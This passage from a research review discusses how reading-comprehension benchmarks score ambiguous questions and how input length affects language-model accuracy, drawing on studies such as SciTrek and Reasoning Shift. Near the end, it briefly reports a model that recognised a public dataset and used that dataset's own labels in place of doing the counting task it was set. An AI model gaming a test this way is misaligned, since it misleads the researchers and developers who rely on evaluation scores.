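Min and colleagues required all the answers. In the film example, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5, because the one date given is valid but the other is missing. Their best model had an F1 of 42.3 on the whole development set and 31.7 on questions with several answers. Much of that shortfall came from incomplete answers. Of 20 partly correct responses they examined, 15 contained only one answer.

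Accepting any valid answer is fairer to a system that was asked for only one, but it requires a list of all the valid answers. Such a list is impossible to compile for an open question such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) separates open questions from ambiguous ones and excludes them when scoring response quality, because no finite list of gold answers would cover them.

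Removing ambiguous examples makes the remaining scores easier to interpret, but the smaller subset no longer tests how a system handles real ambiguity. Removing them also doesn't always raise a system's score. Tedeschi and colleagues describe an earlier study of GLUE that kept only the examples on which all five annotators agreed. This widened the gap between people and systems by more than 3 points on average, and on some tasks the systems scored lower than on the full set, probably because they had learned patterns in the labels.

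Using the range of human answers keeps the doubtful items and gives partial credit for a less popular reading. *SwanNLP at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (2026) describes a competition that similarly has systems rate how plausible each sense of a word is in an ambiguous story. But annotators can also disagree out of carelessness, and the percentages alone don't distinguish a second valid reading from a mistake. Liu and colleagues therefore prefer a set of labels. The best model they trained to predict these sets got the whole set right for 43.6% of examples, compared with about 14% for guessing.

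### Why breakdowns rarely include it

Few reading-comprehension benchmarks report ambiguous examples as a separate subset. Neither the CoQA study nor DROP has a category for ambiguity. Schlegel and colleagues use the heading "lexical ambiguity", but not for word senses, and Adversarial NLI uses the tag "ambiguous" only to mark a flaw in an example. Liu and colleagues point out that benchmark authors systematically exclude ambiguous examples.

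Word senses are also hard to tag usefully. Most common words have several senses in WordNet, so a program that looked them up would tag nearly every question, including many that require no real choice between senses. In the test by Philippov and colleagues, always picking a word's most frequent sense was right 61.6% of the time. A better tag would apply only if the wrong sense leads to a different answer in the passage, as it does with the two banks. Researchers could then replace "bank" with "shore" wherever it refers to the river and see whether the system's errors disappear.

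On the available evidence, ambiguity mainly causes annotators to disagree and does not cause many misreadings. Leading models almost never confuse clearly different senses when given a list of them, although nobody seems to have measured this on a suitable subset of reading-comprehension questions. Unclear questions, however, account for many recorded errors, including a large share of those that Vendrow's team traced to faults in SQuAD 2.0, HotpotQA and DROP. Watson's team also found that GPT-4o did worse on questions that lacked specific details. But if such questions have only one gold answer, a model that always gave a valid answer would also score worse on them.

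## Context length

Unlike the other tags, a long-context tag describes the input. Any question about the boat race would get this tag if the five sentences appeared in a 300-page history of the sailing club.

Length is also a matter of degree, so benchmark authors have to decide what counts as "long". Some experiments below use texts of 3,000 tokens, and others use texts of about a million.

The number of facts a reader needs usually rises with length too. A 300-page history might report 50 races, and a reader who wants to know how many boats failed to finish would have to combine the results of all 50. But the two can vary separately, as this table shows.

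| | Short text | Long text |
|---|---|---|
| One race | The five sentences alone | The same five sentences in a 300-page history |
| 50 races | A two-page list of results | The 50 results scattered through the history |

Comparing ordinary short texts with ordinary long ones often means comparing the top left of this table with the bottom right. A lower score on the long texts could come from the length, the extra races or both. Researchers can isolate length only by comparing texts within one row.

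### Passage length in ordinary benchmarks

Passage length seems to make almost no difference within the range found in most reading-comprehension benchmarks. In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*, Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers write 4,340 multiple-choice questions about passages from seven sources, including children's stories, Wikipedia and graduate-level exams. For half of the questions, the workers tried to write something a model would get wrong. The researchers measured difficulty as human accuracy minus the average accuracy of eight models.

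The correlation between passage length and question difficulty was only 0.01. The passage's source and readability also made little difference. The kind of reasoning a question required mattered more. In a sample of 980 questions, those involving numbers, logic, or relations of time and place were more common among the hard questions than the easy ones.

The longest passages had only about 700 words, so the study can't show what happens with a whole book. The workers also chose what to ask, and a question about a long passage may depend on only one or two of its sentences.

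### The same question in a longer text

In *Same Task, More Tokens*, Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) kept each question fixed and embedded the facts it required in different amounts of irrelevant text, making inputs of about 250 to 3,000 tokens. Each true-or-false question depends on two facts in separate paragraphs. For example, one paragraph establishes that Julie is younger than Julian, another establishes that Samantha is younger than Julie, and the question is whether Samantha is younger than Julian.

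The average accuracy of five models fell from 92% on the shortest inputs to 68% at 3,000 tokens. Since guessing would give 50%, the models lost more than half of their advantage over guessing.

The researchers then varied the padding to find out why:

- When the two relevant paragraphs were next to each other, most models did better than when they were apart, but accuracy still fell with length.
- Padding from unrelated books usually did more harm than paragraphs about other people's ages and the like, although one might expect the unrelated text to be easier to ignore.
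- When the padding consisted only of copies of the two relevant paragraphs, accuracy still fell. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 suffered less from this padding than from irrelevant text.

The copies are the most informative test because the model doesn't have to search for the facts or ignore anything. Length must therefore affect these models in some way beyond making facts harder to find.

On longer inputs, some models also made different kinds of errors, declining to answer more often or increasingly favouring "false". Length would lower such models' scores more on a benchmark whose gold answers were mostly "true" than it did on this balanced one.

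### Finding the facts and using them

A model may fail on a long text because it can't find the relevant facts or because it can't use them once found. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) measured the two separately in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They put the information for a problem at the start of the input and the question at the end, with padding in between. The model had to recite the information and the question word for word in one run and solve the problem in another.

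With 30,000 tokens of padding, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, but its accuracy in solving them fell by 24.2%. This result alone doesn't rule out a failure to find the facts, because a model that can recite a text when asked may not use it when solving a problem.

A further experiment comes closer to ruling out distraction by the padding. The researchers blocked the model's attention to the padding, so that it could process only the information and the question, and the only difference from the short version was the distance between the two. With 30,000 blocked tokens, Llama's accuracy on the general-knowledge problems still fell from 62.8% to 41.7%, and that of Mistral 7B, another small model, from 53.8% to 42.0%. The likely cause is that such distances were rare in the models' training.

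Two larger models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, were much less sensitive. With 30,000 tokens of blank space as padding, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on school mathematics and 1.0 on general knowledge, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on the mathematics. A third large model, Claude, lost 67.6 points on general knowledge, but its published figures may contain an error, because they are identical for two quite different tasks. If the 67.6-point loss is correct, length alone could have a large effect on large models too.

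Du and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the model first copied out the relevant information, then solved the problem from the copy without seeing the long text. On mathematics problems with about 26,000 tokens of padding, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it had scored with no padding. For GPT-4o, which had lost less accuracy, the same method added at most 4 points on questions about collections of documents.

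### Less checking after a long text

Recent reasoning models are also sensitive to context length, apparently for a different reason. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested five models on 400 difficult mathematics problems, presenting each problem once alone and once after a long extract from Shakespeare's plays.

| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy, after the plays | Change in length of reasoning |
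|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | −14% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | −21% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | −43% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | −51% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | −32% |

All five models reasoned less and made more errors, although Gemini's loss of 2.5 points could be due to chance. When the researchers read the reasoning of an older model, Qwen3-32B, they found no sign that the plays had confused it. The model wrote that they were irrelevant and continued. It reached its first candidate answer only slightly sooner than usual, but wrote 36% less text for later steps such as checking.

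To test whether the added text caused this, the researchers took reasoning that Qwen3-32B had almost finished, deleted the last 64 tokens and had the model continue. The model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases when nothing came before the problem, and in 46% when 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare did. The reasoning up to the cut was identical in both cases, so the extra text must have made the model stop earlier.

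These were mathematics problems, not questions about the text, and in a sample of them accuracy fell mainly on the medium and hard ones. If a long passage also makes a model check its work less when it answers questions about that passage, the errors would fall mostly on questions that need several steps. A developer who sees a low score on counting questions about long passages might then blame either the counting or the length, when the two together caused the errors.

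### How SciTrek makes its questions

In all these experiments, the number of relevant facts stays the same while the text grows. In SciTrek, the benchmark by Li and colleagues that also has a subset for negation, both increase. The researchers built it as follows:

1. They gathered 662 scientific articles from eight subjects and combined them into collections of about 64,000, 128,000, 512,000 and one million tokens.
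2. For each collection, they made a small database. One table lists each article's title, the number of words in the title, and its numbers of authors and references. Another lists the authors in order, and a third records which articles cite each other.
3. They wrote query templates in SQL, filled in values from the collection, and ran the queries on the database to get the gold answers. The query `SELECT MAX(author_count) FROM articles`, for instance, returns the highest number of authors.
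4. A language model turned each query into an ordinary question and then turned the question back into a query. The researchers kept the question only if both queries gave the same result.

The test set has 2,121 questions, divided among six skills. The table gives an example of each skill and the scores of two models on collections of up to 128,000 tokens. For the smaller model, it gives scores before and after training on other SciTrek questions.

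| Skill | Example | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregating | What is the highest number of authors of any article? | 48.0% | 5.9% | 43.1% |
| Sorting | How long are the titles, in order of the articles' number of authors? | 47.9% | 0.0% | 21.5% |
| Filtering | How many references do articles with two authors have? | 43.1% | 0.5% | 31.5% |
| Filtering and aggregating | How many title words do the articles with 60 references have in total? | 54.8% | 1.3% | 47.2% |
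| Filtering and sorting | Who are the first and second authors, in reverse order of position? | 40.6% | 0.0% | 25.8% |
| Filtering by relations | How many articles do others cite that cite no others themselves? | 36.8% | 5.2% | 30.4% |

Li and colleagues report that most of the leading models they tested also did worse on sorting than on aggregating, and worst on questions about references and citations. But the percentages in the table suggest it includes only 34 questions on aggregating and 48 on sorting. The margin of error for Qwen3-235B's score on aggregating is about 17 points, so most of the differences between its scores on these skills could be due to chance.

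Exact match also scores sorting more strictly, because a sorted answer is a list and gets no credit if one item is wrong. As in long counts, small errors in reading the articles can add up to a low score, even if the model sorts perfectly.

### Articles or tables?

In the main experiment, the models answered the same questions from the full articles and from the database tables, which average only about 2,000 tokens.

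| Model | Articles, 64,000 tokens | Articles, 128,000 tokens | Tables for the same 64,000 | Tables for the same 128,000 | Tables for one million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 61.0% | 46.5% | 95.2% | 87.8% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 53.3% | 42.0% | 92.3% | 86.2% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.7% | 26.0% | 91.7% | 83.5% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.1% | 11.7% | 69.3% | 53.8% | 16.1% |
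| Qwen3-30B, no thinking | 5.4% | 3.2% | 29.8% | 21.2% | 4.2% |

At 128,000 tokens, o4-mini scored 46.5% with the articles and 87.8% with the tables. The questions, gold answers and number of articles are the same in both conditions, so they can't explain the 41-point gap. Difficulty interpreting the questions can't explain much of it either, since o4-mini answered most of them correctly from the tables.

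The gap still doesn't measure the effect of length alone, because the tables also give the model values it would otherwise have to work out. For example, the tables include the number of references in each article, but a model given the articles has to find the reference list and count perhaps 60 entries. Li and colleagues read the reasoning of three open models and found that the plans were usually sound, but that the models often got such counts wrong.

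Results from one system also provide direct evidence that extracting the facts is hard even from short pieces of text. A language model read the articles in chunks of 16,000 tokens, filled in the tables itself, and answered by running SQL queries. On the collections of 128,000 tokens, the system scored 35.3%, compared with 89.4% when it had the correct tables. It never had to process a long text at once, and its F1 was about the same for collections of every size. The extracting model was fairly weak, so the system might have scored higher with a better one.

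A fault in the test could explain some of the difference. People checked a sample of 120 questions, and their majority answer matched the database for 83.3% of them. But they also worked from the tables, because the articles were too long to read. If an article's number of references differs between its text and the database, only the models that read the article lose points.

A better control would be a shorter text that requires the same work, such as each article's first page and reference list without the pages in between. The model would still have to count the authors and references but would have much less text to search.

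### More articles, longer answers

The collections of 64,000 tokens have 4.2 articles on average, and those of a million tokens have 46.3. Scores fall as the number of articles grows, even when the models get only the tables. With the tables for the largest collections, o4-mini scored 72.6%, 15 points lower than with the tables for the 128,000-token collections. The tables for the largest collections are also longer, but still tiny compared with the articles.

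This makes the decline on full articles difficult to interpret. Between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, o4-mini lost more points with the articles (14.5) than with the tables (7.4), which seems to show that long texts add a difficulty of their own. But the odds of a correct answer fell more with the tables (by a factor of 2.8) than with the articles (by a factor of 1.8). There were only 112 questions at 64,000 tokens, so neither comparison is precise, and the scores don't establish how much of the decline comes from length.

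Exact match exaggerates the decline on the largest collections. The average gold answer grows from 6 words at 64,000 tokens to 64 words at a million, because many answers are lists with an entry for each article. With full articles, GPT-4.1's exact match fell by 88% over that range, from 21.1% to 2.5%, while its F1 fell by 46%, from 36.0% to 19.6%.

### What thinking changed, and what predicted errors

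Thinking affected scores more than model size did. It raised Qwen3-30B's score from 3.2% to 42.0% on articles of 128,000 tokens, and from 21.2% to 86.2% on the corresponding tables. Without thinking, the model failed most questions even on the tables, which were short, so its low score on the articles would be weak evidence that it struggles with long texts. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a thinking budget of only 512 tokens, which probably lowered its scores.

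Li and colleagues also checked which features of a question correlated with errors at 128,000 tokens. All the correlations were weak. The strongest was −0.25, between o4-mini's accuracy and the length of the SQL query, a rough measure of how many operations the question requires. This accounts for about 6% of the variation in whether an answer was right. For models without thinking, such as GPT-4.1, query length made no clear difference, but accuracy was slightly lower on longer questions (−0.21 for GPT-4.1). Many of these models got nearly every question wrong, which leaves little variation for any feature to predict.

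The number of articles correlated with o4-mini's errors at only −0.14, but collections of this size all have roughly the same number of articles, so the number could still matter.

Training provides some evidence that small models lacked a skill they could learn. Rewarding Qwen3-4B for correct answers to SciTrek questions, after it had reasoned about them, raised its accuracy on LongBench v2, a separate benchmark of long documents, dialogues and code, from 35.4% to 45.1%. The same kind of training on two other sets of long-text questions raised it only to 36.1% and 36.8%. Training the model to give SciTrek answers directly lowered its accuracy to 13.3%, probably because it had adapted to SciTrek's answer format and LongBench v2 is multiple-choice.

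### Newer models

SciTrek reports scores for models released between December 2024 and July 2025. Similar tests of newer models show large improvements on some long inputs, but also some new kinds of failure.

Bertsch and colleagues tested four models on questions about the most common category in a long list of short texts. When the models were given the category of every text, so that they only had to find and count the labels, their scores rose by 0.8 to 10.9 points, and the gain was not consistently larger for longer inputs. The models' trouble with long lists therefore didn't come mainly from misclassifying individual texts.

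Many of the failures were missing answers. With 256,000 tokens of input, Gemini 3 Pro used up its output limit on thinking in 45% of cases and returned nothing. GPT-5.2 attempted 32% of the questions and got 52.8% of those right, while the older GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% of those right. GPT-5.2 was thus correct on about 17% of all the questions and GPT-5 on about 37%, but a table of these overall scores would not show that GPT-5.2 scored lower because it declined to answer most questions.

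The number of tokens is also a poor measure of how much a model has to search. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, Jain and Velingker (2026) had models search a list of random letter strings for five consecutive strings in alphabetical order. GPT-5.4 succeeded 92% of the time when the list had 26,000 strings in 128,000 tokens. It succeeded 10% of the time when the strings were shorter and the same number of tokens held 60,000 of them.

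The arrangement of the list mattered just as much. Claude Opus 4.6 found the right sequence in 97% of the lists. With eight almost-alphabetical sequences scattered through each list, it found the right one in 1%, and with the eight placed close to the right answer, it did so in 98%. The input was equally long in all three versions, so its length can't explain the difference. However, many of the failures occurred because models reached a limit of 16,000 output tokens, and lists of random letters are not much like prose.

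Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, did well on inputs of up to a million tokens. On a test of following links through a large network, it had an F1 of 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, according to the website Agentpedia, which cites Anthropic's system card. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1. On the easier task of finding the points that link directly to a given one, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens. So a leading model can still find what it needs in an input of that length, but how much accuracy it loses depends heavily on the task.

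High scores on long-context tests also need checking. *LCM* (2026) describes a counting task with about 131,000 tokens of input in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the public dataset behind the question and counted the dataset's own labels. The researchers excluded such cases from their results.

Results on ordinary long texts are less clear. In *SagaScale* (2026), which asks questions about full-length novels, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on longer books, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about the same at every length. Longer novels also have different questions, so the decline could have other causes, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's steady score shows that longer books needn't be harder. In *LongSocialBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 60.0% on questions about long online discussions, and 66.7% when it reasoned step by step. Researchers could test whether length was the problem by asking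 the same questions about only the posts needed to answer them.
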